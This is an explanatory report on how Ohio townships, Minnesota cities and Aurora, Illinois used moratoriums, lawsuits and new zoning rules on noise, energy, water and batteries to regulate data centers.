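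Shawnee Township's 18-month pause also covered battery storage and solar energy fields, so officials had more rules to write (WLIO's *Shawnee Township approves 18-month moratorium on data centers, energy projects*). Warren Township's trustees voted 3–0 in November for a six-month pause, to give zoning board members time to prepare guidelines, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Warren Township places moratorium on data centers* (2026).

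### What Pierce Township gained from two extensions

Pierce Township, near Cincinnati, adopted an eight-month pause on February 11, 2026. The township's *A Resolution Initiating a Zoning Moratorium for Data Center Uses* (2026) gives as one reason that its zoning neither defined nor specifically regulated data centers. No developer had a project there at the time.

The trustees first extended the eight-month pause to February 2027 to give the zoning commission more time to write rules. Then Crane, a San Francisco company, presented a plan for a 300 MW data center near the closed Beckjord power plant. WCPO's *300MW data center proposed for Pierce Township near Beckjord despite moratorium* reported that Crane was looking at three parcels of wooded hillside and planned a study of the grid connection in September and October.

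A week after the presentation, the trustees extended the pause again, to May 31, 2027. Their chairman, Allen Freeman, told residents, "We are not considering a data center." Not everyone at the meeting was opposed. WVXU's *Pierce Township extends data center moratorium* reports that one resident argued that hospitals and other infrastructure would depend on data centers, and another wanted development on the old power plant site.

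Halloran (2026) reported in *Data centers, nuclear power on their way to being banned* that the trustees voted unanimously in November to have the zoning commission write a ban on data centers and nuclear power. The February deadline was then about three months away, which would have left little time for the amendment procedure. The second extension gave the township about six months.

The extra time carries some legal risk because the pause will have lasted more than 15 months, well past the one-year mark in the *Tahoe-Sierra* warning. However, Crane's position was fairly weak because the company had not submitted a formal application when the trustees voted.

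### Changing the zoning without a pause

Some townships changed their rules permanently instead of pausing. Since August 21, 2026, Liberty Township, in Butler County, has required a public hearing and a final vote by the trustees on every data center proposal. Before the change, a developer needed approval only from the board of zoning appeals, and in some cases needed no approval at all. Todd Minniear, president of the board of trustees, doubted that the issues would be settled within 12 months, according to WOSU's *Liberty Township residents will get to weigh in on future data centers*.

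In St. Albans Township, the zoning commission recommended deleting telecommunications, internet service providers and similar businesses from the list of permitted uses. The change was explained at the hearing as "just removing the uses", not a ban on data centers (St. Albans Township, 2026). In practice, the deletion would have much the same effect as a ban, and it could also keep out smaller businesses in those categories.

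The village of South Bloomfield went further and eliminated all its industrial zoning, which also keeps out factories. Vienna Township, in northeastern Ohio, was considering limits on noise or megawatts. Trustee Phil Pegg told WYSU, "We can't just ban an industry. What we can do is regulate it." Pierce Township's trustees evidently disagree, and a developer could challenge their ban in court if they adopt it.

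### State bills, ballot measures and court rulings

The legislature gave townships little help. An expanded version of House Bill 646, the bill that Muhlenberg's trustees were watching, would have created a separate electric rate class for data centers, capped local tax abatements at 50% and regulated water use. It stalled on June 10, 2026, because House members objected to extending a sales tax break, according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). Democrats had proposed other bills that could make it easier for communities to veto data centers. By early December, the legislature appears not to have passed any law expressly allowing townships to pause data centers.

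The group Conserve Ohio also tried to amend the state constitution to ban data centers with a peak load above 25 MW, which would rule out most modern ones, according to Henry's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*. A statewide ban would cover even places like Hamilton Township, where a local pause has nothing to suspend. The campaign needed 413,000 valid signatures by July 1 but had 76,626 in June, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026). It is now aiming for the 2027 ballot.

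Local campaigns did better. *Data Centers Are on the November Ballot in These 18 Ohio Communities* (Sivaram, 2026) listed the places that would vote, and the results favored restrictions. The industry responded by promising to earn local trust, according to *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (Pirani, 2026).

The most important court ruling concerned the village of Lordstown. Bristolville 25 Developer bought industrial land there in February 2025 to build a data center and asked for a site-plan review that October. The next day, an official told the company that the review could not proceed until the village council had voted on a ban. The council adopted the ban two weeks after the company's request. After the company sued, the council replaced the ban with a temporary moratorium, which it extended by 180 days in June 2026.

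In October the Ohio Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Lordstown did not have to review the plan, because the council had banned data centers at the time. The ruling shows that filing before a ban takes effect does not always guarantee a review. The ruling is less useful to townships because Lordstown is a village and has home rule.

Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court* reported that K-Nova had asked the same court to make Commercial Point, a village in Pickaway County, process its site plan despite an 18-month moratorium. The Lordstown decision may not settle that dispute, because it relied on an outright ban and Commercial Point has only a pause. It is unclear whether the court had ruled on K-Nova's request by December.

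### The Ohio cases compared

| Place | Action | Main obstacle | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton Township | Trustees discussed creating zoning | No zoning permits to withhold; construction had begun | No legal means to stop the project; unclear whether zoning followed |
| Muhlenberg Township | 12-month pause | New zoning still to write; state bill stalled | Pause runs to February 3, 2027 |
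| Ashville (village) | Rescinded its pause and approved a development deal | Residents' referendum petition | Court ordered the village to forward the petition; final outcome unclear |
| Jerome Township | Nine-month pause | Some projects probably held earlier approvals | Township approved permits during the pause; later rules unclear |
| Athens Township | Pause of up to one year | Part of the site is in Dover Township | Pause runs to about August 2027 |
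| Jackson Township | One-year pause | A city can annex the land | Pause runs to May 2027 |
| Madison and St. Clair townships | Rejected Trenton's annexation petition | County commissioners had the final decision | Trenton withdrew; Amazon could still apply through the townships |
| Scioto Township (Pickaway County) | 12-month pause | Trustees disagreed over length | Pause runs to March 2027 |
| Pierce Township | Eight-month pause, extended twice | A 300 MW proposal arrived before the rules were ready | Pause runs to May 31, 2027; zoning commission is to write a ban |
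| Liberty Township | Permanent zoning change | Trustees doubted that a 12-month pause would be enough | Every proposal needs a hearing and a trustees' vote |
| Lordstown (village) | Ban, then a pause | Developer's lawsuit | Village won in the Ohio Supreme Court |

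## Projects already under way, exemptions and lawsuits

Lordstown banned data centers while a developer was waiting for a site-plan review, and the village won in court. Two neighboring Minnesota suburbs, Eagan and Inver Grove Heights, faced lawsuits in the summer of 2026 that they were less certain to win. Eagan had no new application on file when it adopted its pause, but the owner of an existing data center sued. Inver Grove Heights paused a project that already met its zoning code, then exempted it eleven weeks later to end a lawsuit.

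### Exempt, pause or negotiate

A council that adopts a pause can exempt projects already in the approval process. This removes the developers' main reason to sue, but the building that alarmed residents may go up under the old rules. The council can instead pause those projects too and defend that decision in court. It can also offer to exempt a project if its developer accepts conditions that the zoning code does not require.

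The risk to a project depends on how far along it is, and an operating data center has the strongest protection. If new zoning makes an existing use unlawful, Minnesota law generally lets the owner continue, repair and improve it, but not expand it.

A developer who has only filed an application is in a weaker position than one who has started building. In Minnesota, a vested right to continue under the old rules usually depends on how far construction has progressed. The state's supreme court applied this principle in *Ridgewood Development Co. v. State* (1980).

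If the zoning code makes data centers a conditional use, the council can attach conditions to a project and, with good reasons, refuse it. If they are a permitted use, the council has to approve a project that meets the written standards, so it has little to bargain with except the threat of a pause.

### Eagan Capital's case against the pause

Eagan let the two data centers it had already approved go ahead. No other applications were pending, so no developer could plausibly say that the council had aimed the pause at its project. Eagan Capital, which already owned a data center in the city, challenged the pause.

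In its complaint of June 15, 2026, the company alleged that Eagan had no authority to suspend data center development. It argued that the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission has "exclusive authority to regulate electricity demand", MPR News reported. The company also pointed out that the moratorium exempts data centers that use less electricity, according to FOX 9. The city replied that it was confident in its position and would vigorously defend the moratorium.

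The broad claim looks weak because section 462.355 expressly lets Minnesota cities adopt pauses. The electricity claim is more serious because one of Eagan's two tests is a 20 MW limit.

Both news outlets report a damages claim of $50,000, a small sum for a data center owner, but that may be only a minimum. When a plaintiff seeks more than $50,000 in damages that a court has yet to calculate, Minnesota's court rules allow the complaint to say only that the amount is more than $50,000. If Eagan Capital used that standard wording, its actual claim could be much larger.

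### Is a megawatt limit a rule about electricity?

The commission sets rates and terms of service for eight major electric and gas utilities, including Xcel Energy and Dakota Electric Association. That authority covers their service to data centers.

Eagan's ordinance applies to a landowner who wants a building permit, and it uses the building's electricity demand to separate large projects from small ones. A zoning code may similarly use the number of seats in a theater to decide how much parking the owner must provide. The ordinance does not regulate whom a utility serves or what it charges.

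Minnesota courts use a test from *Mangold Midwest Co. v. Village of Richfield* (1966) to decide whether state law has taken over a subject. They first ask what the local rule regulates. They then ask whether state law covers that subject so fully that it has become solely a state concern, whether the legislature has indicated as much, and whether local rules would harm people across the state.

Much therefore depends on how the subject is defined. Eagan Capital has a reasonable case if the subject is electricity demand, but the city should win if it is the size and location of buildings. The city can also point out that state law expressly overrides local zoning for large power plants and transmission lines with a state permit, while the legislature has passed nothing similar for data centers.

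Eagan Capital's best argument is about the practical effect of the city's limit. Even if a utility were willing to supply 25 MW to a new building in Eagan on good terms, the owner could not build it. If every city set its own limit, councils would together influence how fast electricity demand grows, and the commission reviews utilities' plans for meeting that demand.

Eagan's reasons for the limit could also matter. If the city defends the limit as a way to protect the power grid, it comes closer to doing the commission's work. Noise, waste heat and backup generators are safer reasons because they affect neighboring land, which zoning normally covers. The city's study covers both noise and energy use, so either side could cite it.

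Eagan seems to have the better case, and if it lost, the ruling might be narrow. A court could strike down the 20 MW test and leave the 500-foot test in place. The council could then measure size in square feet, as Minneapolis and Mattoon do. A ruling after the pause expires in February 2027 would still help decide whether the city can use megawatts in its permanent rules.

### The chillers on Pilot Knob Road

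Eagan Capital and the city are also in dispute over cooling equipment at the former Unisys site, which the City of Eagan's *Eagan establishes data center moratorium* lists at 3199 Pilot Knob Road. City staff found temporary chillers, which remove heat from the building, operating there on trailers without the required permits.

In May 2026 the council denied Eagan Capital an interim use permit, which allows a particular use of land for a limited time and is unrelated to an interim ordinance. The city told MPR News that the proposed use was not lawful under the property's current zoning. State law requires an interim use to conform to the zoning, so the chillers had to comply even though they were temporary.

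The company sued over the moratorium the following month. The city's public response dealt largely with the chillers, which suggests that officials saw the two disputes as connected. They are legally separate, so a court could reject the 20 MW limit and still find that the chillers needed permits.

The permit dispute may still weaken the claim for damages. Eagan Capital would have to show that the pause cost it money. If the ordinary zoning already prohibited its plans, the pause may not have caused any loss.

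The court had scheduled a hearing in the company's suit for August 12. On November 2 the city announced its own legal action in the chiller dispute. No ruling in either case appears to have become public by early December.

### Inver Grove Heights: a project that met the code

QLevr, a Florida company, wanted to build a data center of about 54,000 square feet on Carmen Avenue in Inver Grove Heights. The 13.9-acre site, in an industrial zone next to a small airport, previously housed a company called Travel Tags. The data center would start at 3 MW and grow to 5 MW, according to West St. Paul Reader's *Proposed Data Center for Inver Grove Heights* (2026).

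QLevr promised to pay for the new power infrastructure. Its closed-loop cooling system would need about 70,000 gallons of water at the start, less than 3% of what the city uses in a day. The company also said a 23-foot wall with sound-absorbing panels would keep noise from the backup generators to 45 decibels at the property line, below the city's nighttime limit of 50.

These promises did not persuade many neighbors. FOX 9's *Inver Grove Heights City Council votes to pass data center moratorium* (2026) quotes Morgan Guillard, who works at a nearby senior home and feared that residents would hear or even feel a constant hum while receiving care. Another speaker described the site as his backyard and expected his home to lose value.

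The project complied with the city's code, so several planning commissioners who opposed it found no legal basis for refusing it. Jason Ziemer, the city's community development director, said that a project meeting the minimum standards had "a right to proceed", according to Hoodline's *Inver Grove Heights Pauses Data Center Plans After 3-2 Vote* (2026).

The main steps were:

- April 7, 2026: The planning commission approved the proposal 6–3.
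- April 16: QLevr threatened to sue if the city stopped the project or adopted a moratorium.
- April 27: The council unanimously postponed a decision on the site plan to gather more information.
- May 11: The council voted 3–2 for a one-year pause that included pending applications.
- May 26: The council delayed its next vote on the pause after another warning from QLevr.
- June 22: A meeting ended amid shouting before the council could take the final vote.
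- June 26: The council passed the pause 3–2.
- July: QLevr sued in Dakota County District Court.
- September 14: The council voted 3–1 to exempt QLevr's project.

### Why the council voted more than once

Inver Grove Heights normally votes on an ordinance at each of three readings. The city's *2025 05 27 City Council Actions* (2025) refers to a "3rd & Final" reading of another measure. The May 11 vote on the data center pause was therefore probably the first of the three, although CBS News reported it as an approval.

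The council was due to hold the second reading on May 26 and could have waived the third, according to FOX 9's *Inver Grove Heights threatened with legal action over planned data center*. Instead it put the matter off until June, as FOX 9's *Data center ban proposal paused by Inver Grove Heights City Council* reported.

NoticeRegistry's *Ordinance — Inver Grove Heights* (2026) conflicts with this sequence, listing the pause, Ordinance 1527, as adopted on May 11. June 26 is the more likely date of final adoption, because several news outlets reported a vote that day and the city expects the pause to last until June 2027. The discrepancy does not affect QLevr's main argument, since the company had applied before either date.

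When it voted in June, the council also postponed QLevr's site plan again. Residents had petitioned for an environmental assessment worksheet, a state review of whether a project could have significant environmental effects. They had collected 712 signatures and needed only 100. The review does not approve or reject a project, but the petition could delay QLevr's by up to 30 days, according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights approves one-year moratorium on data centers*.

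The petition gave residents a way to slow one project without changing the zoning. In the transcript of *Inver Grove Heights City Council Meeting of August 24, 2026* (Red Tape Recordings, 2026), a speaker was still defending such reviews as the work of qualified consultants. By mid-September, however, the site plan was back on the council's schedule.

### Who the developer was

News outlets named three different companies. CBS News attributed the proposal to Fortress Investment Group. Hoodline cited a report in Finance & Commerce, a Minnesota business newspaper, that named T5 Data Centers of Atlanta as the applicant.

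The evidence best supports QLevr as the company behind the project, because its lawyers wrote to the city and it brought the lawsuit. Fortress or T5 may have been a partner, but the published accounts do not explain how either was connected to QLevr. The accounts also differ on who owned the land. FOX 9 called QLevr the property owner, whereas MPR News described the owner as a separate party that joined QLevr in calling the moratorium unlawful.

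### $150 million, $20 million and $1 million

Three sums dominated the council's discussions, and they measure different things.

| Amount | What it was | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| More than $150 million | Damages that QLevr said it would suffer if the city stopped the project | QLevr's letters before the lawsuit |
| $20 million | The award in the city's scenario for losing the case | The low end of the developer's estimates |
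| $1 million | The most that the city's insurance would pay | The city's policy |

Jason Kuboushek, a lawyer the League of Minnesota Cities had hired for the dispute, told the council in June that he could not confirm the $150 million, but that he expected a court to award some damages if QLevr won.

The largest figure, more than $150 million, needs particular caution because it is the value of the whole data center, according to Baxtel's *QLevr*, an industry directory entry. If QLevr based its claim on that value, the claim would have included money the company had not yet spent.

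The $20 million figure was one of the developer's own estimates, which were based on contracts and other sunk costs. No court had tested them. Kuboushek calls the figure "the low number that was proposed" in *Inver Grove Heights City Council approves moratorium carve-out for proposed data center* (Coen, 2026).

Taxpayers would still have had to cover whatever the insurance did not. In the city's $20 million scenario, a household's city tax would rise by about two-thirds, from $1,833 to $3,053. The scenario seems to put the whole cost into a single year's tax bills, because dividing the uninsured $19 million by the $1,220 increase gives roughly 15,600 households, close to the number one would expect in a city of about 36,000 people. A city may be able to borrow and spread the cost over several years, but it would then also pay interest.

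### The exemption of September 14

The prospect of a large award changed at least one vote. Council Member Tony Scales had supported the pause in June after residents said they would stand with the city. Many had said they were willing to see tax money spent on legal fees, which are usually much smaller than a $20 million judgment.

By September, Scales had concluded that fighting on would cost residents a lot of money and that "it's still going to happen", according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights data center project exempted from city moratorium* (2026). QLevr's lawyers had offered to drop the suit without damages if the city exempted the project. The council agreed, but the pause still applies to other projects.

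Council Member Mary T'Kach voted against the exemption because she thought the city might have won in court. Minnesota law gave that view some support. QLevr's lawyers argued that the city could not apply the pause to an application filed earlier, but the interim ordinance statute protects only the deadline for a decision and does not entitle the developer to approval. QLevr had also not begun construction, so its claim to a vested right was doubtful.

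QLevr had a stronger argument when it accused Inver Grove Heights of changing course "at the eleventh hour" to stop one project. In *Medical Services, Inc. v. City of Savage* (1992), the Minnesota Court of Appeals rejected a pause that a city had used to delay a single project. Inver Grove Heights had proposed its pause while QLevr's application was pending, and Hoodline reported that the city specifically included the Travel Tags property.

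Inver Grove Heights could have cited *Pawn America Minnesota v. City of St. Louis Park* (2010) in response. In that case, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a temporary ban on new pawnshops, even though one company's plan to open one had prompted the ban. St. Louis Park had authorized a study and was not merely using the ban to block the company. Inver Grove Heights had also ordered a study, and its pause covered every data center.

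A court that finds a pause invalid can order the city to process the application. To collect damages, a developer generally has to prove more, such as a taking of its property or a violation of its constitutional rights, so losing in court would not automatically have cost the city $20 million.

Even so, the council had good reason to settle. A one-in-ten chance of a $20 million award would mean an expected loss of $2 million, twice the insurance limit, before counting legal costs above the policy. By refusing to settle, the city could hope to keep out one 5 MW data center, and QLevr might still have built it after a delay. Zane Hebert said "gotta know when you're beat" and supported the exemption for much the same reason, though he blamed the council for being unprepared.

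The council was to consider the site plan on September 28, when it expected QLevr to agree to safeguards against noise and other problems. Those promises would be the city's main gain from negotiating. It is unclear whether the council approved the plan that night or whether the safeguards went beyond what QLevr had already offered. T'Kach said she wanted to review the city's ordinances so the city would not face the same situation again.

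### Challenges in other states

The developer DC BLOX sued over Nashville's moratorium, arguing that the city had imposed it hastily after news of a planned data center near the zoo, which violated the company's right to equal protection, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). Akers's *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* reports that a federal court largely dismissed the suit in October 2026, but without prejudice, so the company may be able to file again. One reason was the company's inconsistent account of its property interest, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The ruling therefore does not settle what Minnesota's statute allows or whether a city may use a megawatt limit.

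A California court ruled against Imperial County in September. It found too little evidence of a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, which California law requires for an emergency moratorium (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). Minnesota's interim ordinance statute has no such requirement, so a city that has authorized a study can act before a threat is immediate.

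The Logan County, Illinois, board approved a 12-month moratorium in May 2026, while the company Hut 8 was planning a $5 billion data center near Latham. The county's state's attorney then declared the moratorium invalid without a court ruling, and officials prepared to consider the project's applications as early as August (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*). Logan County does not have the home rule powers that Aurora used for its pause.

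## Writing permanent rules before the pause ends: Aurora

Aurora wrote its permanent rules in six months. Because it has home rule, it did not need a statute authorizing a moratorium. The city paused new data centers on September 25, 2025, and the council adopted four ordinances on March 24, 2026. The original 180-day pause had expired the day before, but a 30-day extension kept it in effect.

### Data centers in the warehouse category

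Before the pause, Aurora's zoning code did not define a data center. City staff treated data centers as warehouses, a permitted use, so developers usually did not need a public hearing or a council vote. The code also had no noise, water or electricity standards for data centers. Data centers attract few trucks, which are the main way a warehouse affects its neighbors, but they run cooling equipment day and night.

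The city had received dozens of complaints about its data centers, including their emissions and the vibration when generators ran in an emergency, according to The Voice's *Aurora City Council approves six-month data center moratorium*. Many of the complaints came from people living near CyrusOne, the city's largest data center, close to Interstate 88. Construction there began in 2009, according to Daily Herald's *Aurora restricts where new data centers can be built*. The Real Deal (2025) reported that neighbors called the noise from its backup generators "unlivable".

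The other source of noise was the chillers, which run constantly, while generators run only during tests and power cuts. CBS News' *Aurora City Council approves proposed restrictions for new data centers* reported that Laura Evans, who lives near CyrusOne, said she could hear the chiller fans in her yard and even in the shower.

More centers were on the way. In September 2025, John Curley, the city's chief development services officer, said five projects were seeking approval. City of Aurora's *Data Centers*, a set of answers to frequently asked questions, gives the size of the four centers then operating as 9 to 98 MW. (The city's later announcements count five.)

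### The 10–1 vote and the routes around the pause

The council voted 10–1 at a special meeting to adopt the pause. Alderman Carl Franco cast the only no vote, arguing that the council lacked the information to justify such a sweeping measure and that the pause could discourage investment. Mayor John Laesch had been telling labor groups and data center operators that the city wanted balance and did not intend to keep the industry out.

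The pause also stopped new warehouses for six months. Staff explained that the code had no separate category for data centers, so the city had to pause the whole category that included both to be sure of covering data centers.

City of Aurora's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations* (2026) lists two routes that remained open to developers during the pause, a hardship appeal and the conditional processing of new applicants. In a hardship appeal, a developer could ask for an exception by showing that the pause caused undue hardship. Columbia Law School recommends this kind of process.

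The second route appears to have let staff start work on an application while the city was still writing its rules. The name suggests approval would have depended on meeting conditions, probably including the new standards. It is unclear whether any developer used either route.

The hardship appeal also gave the city a reason to finish the new rules quickly. A project that won an exception could go ahead under the old warehouse rules, possibly without a council vote and without the proposed limits on noise, water or energy. Staff warned that a longer pause could lead more developers to apply for exceptions, so they preferred to adopt the new rules rather than keep extending the pause.

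### What the staff study found

Four officials covering development, zoning, sustainability and law led the study. Staff compared the rules of 15 communities and consulted neighboring cities, including Naperville and Yorkville. City of Aurora's *Proposed Changes to Data Center Requirements* (2026), the staff presentation of March 18, lists organizations they had met or planned to meet, including CyrusOne, the data center company Edged, an industry coalition, environmental groups and the American Civil Liberties Union.

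Residents could comment at public meetings, at an open house and through an online survey. Many survey respondents wanted a permanent ban, and several pointed to Naperville, which had turned down similar projects. Their main concerns were higher utility bills, water use, air pollution and noise. Respondents may have felt more strongly than most residents, so the survey is better evidence of what worried respondents than of how many residents wanted a ban.

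Staff found that a well-designed center can keep sound near residential property lines to about 50 to 60 decibels, though some centers exceed 90. They had found Illinois's existing noise standards hard to measure and enforce, so they proposed a simpler limit that an engineer could check at the edge of the site.

Northern Illinois belongs to PJM, a regional power grid covering 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity for future demand, and the auction price had risen above $329 per megawatt-day. Analysts named data centers as one cause. Consumer advocates estimated that the higher price added 10% to 15% to many customers' supply charges.

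A survey respondent described a much larger bill increase than that, from about $125 a month to $750, which capacity prices alone can't explain. Aurora has little control over the cost of electricity, since a new data center in another PJM state can also raise prices in the city. Aurora can require efficient buildings, but it can't decide how utilities divide the cost of new power lines among their customers.

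A data center's water use depends more on its cooling system than on the size of the building. A 100 MW center with evaporative cooling, which removes heat by evaporating water, may use from hundreds of thousands to several million gallons a day. With air cooling or a closed loop, it may use little more water than a warehouse does. Water was a particular concern because some communities in northern Illinois are drawing on deep aquifers faster than rain can refill them. Joliet, for example, is building a pipeline to bring in water from Lake Michigan.

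Staff expected a typical data center to provide 20 to 100 permanent jobs. A $350 million CyrusOne project that broke ground in 2024 was to create 20, or one for every $17.5 million invested. The council had asked for an assessment of fiscal impacts. Staff acknowledged that the city expected tax revenue, but they did not estimate the amount in their answers to residents or their March 18 presentation. Without an estimate, residents and council members could not easily judge how much money the city might give up by adopting strict limits.

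### Getting four ordinances through in five weeks

The package had four parts. One ordinance covered the operation of data centers and the privacy of biometric data, such as fingerprints. Another added data centers to the zoning code, a third dealt with warehouses and vibration, and the last changed the building code. They followed this schedule:

- February 18 and March 4, 2026: The planning and zoning commission considered the two zoning ordinances.
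- March 3: A council committee reviewed the operating rules and building code changes.
- March 18: The same committee reviewed the zoning ordinances, and the full council discussed all four as a committee.
- March 24: The council voted.

Aurora's moratorium was due to expire on March 23, according to the City of Aurora's *City Council Approves Regulations on Data Centers* (2026), so a developer filing the next morning might have claimed the right to a review under the warehouse rules. In notes for the March 3 presentation, the City of Aurora (2026) warned that any delay would force it to use a 30-day extension. The city used the extension even though the vote took place on schedule.

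The city says its Development Services Department invoked the extension before the meeting. Northern Public Radio's *Aurora passes some of the strongest data center regulations in Illinois* (2026) attributes the extension to the council. The city's account is more specific and probably correct. The extension could have lasted until about April 22, but the city considers the moratorium to have ended when the council adopted the new rules.

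The council also avoided a second gap. Under the March 18 version, a data center with zoning approval by April 1 would have been exempt from the new standards. The final operating ordinance moved the cutoff to March 25, the day after the vote, leaving developers no time to get approval under the old rules.

### The rules for new and existing centers

New data centers became a conditional use, so each one now needs a public hearing and the council's approval. The developer must also sign an agreement with the city to follow the standards. Existing centers kept their approvals but must now meet reporting and testing requirements.

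| Subject | New centers | Existing centers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at the property line | 56 decibels by day, 46 at night | No new limit; independent test every year |
| Rooftop chillers | At least 1,500 feet from homes, schools and hospitals | May stay where they are |
| Ground-level chillers and generators | At least 1,000 feet from the same uses | May stay where they are |
| Energy | Power usage effectiveness of 1.2 or less | Annual report |
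| Water | Water usage effectiveness of 0.2 or less; no evaporative cooling | Annual report |
| On-site power | Renewables for 25% of peak load, or batteries for 50% of it for 15 minutes | Required only if the center expands |
| Generator tests | Weekdays, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m.; no more than two at once | Same |

The figures for the two efficiency ratios come from the zoning text that staff recommended on March 13 (City of Aurora, 2026). The city's summary of the adopted rules confirms limits on energy and water but does not give the numbers. The council changed the noise limits before adopting that text, so the efficiency figures are slightly less certain than the others.

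### Noise, vibration and distance

Staff had proposed limits of 59 decibels by day and 49 at night. The council lowered them to 56 and 46, according to WGN's *White noise on steroids* (2026). A three-decibel cut halves the sound energy, although most listeners would notice only a small difference. The nighttime limit is four decibels below the 50-decibel limit for QLevr's project in Inver Grove Heights.

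Under the recommended text, the city measures sound at the data center's boundary. Sound reaching a home 1,500 feet from rooftop chillers should therefore be below the limit. Staff estimated that their original daytime limit would mean about 40 decibels at the nearest home. By the same reasoning, the lower limit would mean about 37.

The limit may be less effective against the constant, low-frequency sound that bothers CyrusOne's neighbors most. They told the council that this sound was a problem as well as the volume. The recommended text uses A-weighted decibels, which count low frequencies less because human ears are less sensitive to them. At 100 hertz, a deep hum, this lowers the reading by about 19 decibels. A center could meet the limit and still produce a hum that people hear indoors.

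The vibration standards may help with part of that problem. Generators need mounts that isolate their vibration from the ground, and less movement is permitted at higher frequencies. A new center must also monitor vibration continuously along any boundary within 1,000 feet of homes, schools or hospitals. Staff described this as monitoring every 500 feet, but their recommended text calls for spacing of "no less than 500 feet", which, read literally, would let a developer put the monitors farther apart.

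News reports differ on how far generators and chillers had to be from homes. CBS News gave 1,500 feet for both. The Daily Herald gave 1,500 feet for rooftop chillers and 1,000 feet for generators and ground-level chillers, and said the city would not allow generators on roofs. The Daily Herald's version is more likely to be right because it matches the recommended text in every detail.

These distances apply to the equipment, whereas Eagan's 500-foot test applies to the whole data center. A developer in Aurora could therefore put a building fairly close to homes if the chillers and generators were on the far side. The rules still exclude a lot of land, since a single home keeps rooftop chillers off at least 162 acres around it.

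Alderman Shweta Baid proposed a half-mile distance, which would have excluded about 503 acres around each home, but the proposal failed. Curley said that even with the shorter distances, few places were left for a data center unless a developer demolished existing buildings. Staff had counted only 191 vacant acres in the city's office, research and light industrial district, split among 20 parcels. The two manufacturing districts had four vacant parcels of more than five acres, totaling 43 acres.

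The planning commission had recommended prohibiting data centers in two of those three districts. Staff restored both districts as possible locations after receiving advice that a prohibition could lead to a lawsuit. They had told residents that a city usually cannot ban a particular use altogether. But a distance rule that leaves almost no suitable land could have nearly the same effect as a ban, and a developer might argue this in court.

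### Checking the noise before a center opens

A developer must measure the existing sound for a week before building and submit an engineer's forecast of how loud the center will be. The forecast could be wrong, or the design could change after approval. Staff knew of one center in Aurora that reached full operation more than six and a half years after planning approval.

The building code changes address this delay. Under the version staff presented on March 18, the developer must submit new sound and vibration forecasts when applying to fit out a data hall, the room that holds the computers. An engineer chosen by the city then tests the finished equipment at full operation. The developer pays the cost of the test plus 10%, and the center cannot get permission to open until it passes. The test is a stronger safeguard than a forecast alone because the city can much more easily insist on repairs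 to a noisy chiller before the owner has customers.

The mailed notices may be less useful. Staff planned to send letters to properties within 250 feet of a proposed site. Homes have to be at least 1,000 feet from the generators, so for a small site the letters might not reach any residents. They would have to learn about the proposal from the sign at the site, a newspaper notice or the city's website.

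### How the efficiency ratios work

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that no electricity went to cooling, lighting or other equipment. The industry average is about 1.5 to 1.6, and Aurora's limit is 1.2.

A center that draws 40 MW at a PUE of 1.2 uses about 33.3 MW for its computers and 6.7 MW for everything else. At the industry average PUE, a center with the same computers would draw 50 to 53 MW. The limit therefore saves 10 to 13 MW, more than the smallest of the city's four operating centers draws.

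Water usage effectiveness, or WUE, is the liters of water used for each kilowatt-hour the computers consume. Aurora's limit is 0.2, and the recommended text counts only drinking-quality water. If the computers in the 40 MW center ran at full power all day, they would use 800,000 kilowatt-hours. The center could use up to 160,000 liters of water that day, or about 42,000 gallons, roughly what 140 households use in a day.

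The same text bans evaporative chillers that use drinking water. The city's summary describes this more broadly as a ban on evaporative cooling. If the council adopted the narrower wording, a developer might still be able to use reclaimed water.

Meeting both limits may be harder than the city suggested. Evaporative cooling uses a lot of water but often saves electricity, so a center that gives it up may find it harder to stay below a PUE of 1.2. City staff told residents that existing centers were already meeting the requirements and gave six examples:

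| Example | PUE | WUE | Shown to meet both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colovore (Aurora) | About 1.33 | Probably low | No |
| Meta | 1.08 to 1.10 | About 0.24 | No |
| LuxConnect | About 1.3 | About 0.206 | No |
| Google | 1.06 to 1.10 | Not regularly published | Unknown |
| Amazon Web Services | 1.04 to 1.15 | Not widely published | Unknown |
| Switch | About 1.18 | Not widely published | Unknown |

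None of the six demonstrably meets both limits. Meta's figure for water is close, and the companies that don't publish theirs may do better, so meeting both is probably possible. But the examples don't prove the city's point, and Colovore's center in Aurora would miss the energy limit.

### Solar panels or batteries

A new or expanded center must also have its own renewable power or batteries. Renewable equipment must have a rated capacity of at least 25% of the center's peak demand, or 10 MW for a 40 MW center. Batteries must be able to supply half the peak demand for 15 minutes. For the same center, that means supplying 20 MW, which requires 5 megawatt-hours (MWh) of stored energy.

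Most developers will probably choose batteries. A solar farm usually needs at least five acres per megawatt, so 10 MW of ground panels would take 50 acres, more than all four vacant manufacturing parcels combined. Rooftop panels need no extra land, and one New Jersey data center that staff cited has about 7.2 MW of them. But on many buildings they would have to share the roof with chillers.

Meeting the 25% requirement with solar panels would also supply much less than 25% of the energy a data center could use, because panels reach their rated capacity only in strong sunshine. If they averaged 15% to 20% of that capacity over the year, 10 MW of panels would supply about 4% to 5% of the energy a 40 MW center could use.

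The battery requirement is easier to meet. The New Jersey center has a 23 MWh battery, more than four times the minimum Aurora would set for a 40 MW center. Another of the city's examples, in the Pacific Northwest, can supply 31 MW for two hours. A 20 MW battery of that design would store 40 MWh, eight times that minimum.

Fifteen minutes is long enough to help the grid through a sudden drop in voltage or give generators time to start. It won't help much on a hot afternoon when demand stays high for hours, which is when extra demand is most likely to raise electricity costs. The recommended text requires batteries to discharge first during grid emergencies and peak periods declared by the utility, but a minimum-size battery would soon run out.

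If an independent study shows that neither option is feasible on site, the developer can buy new renewable power from elsewhere on the regional grid or invest in local energy or battery projects. The city also banned nuclear power at data centers, including small modular reactors.

### What changed for CyrusOne and other existing centers

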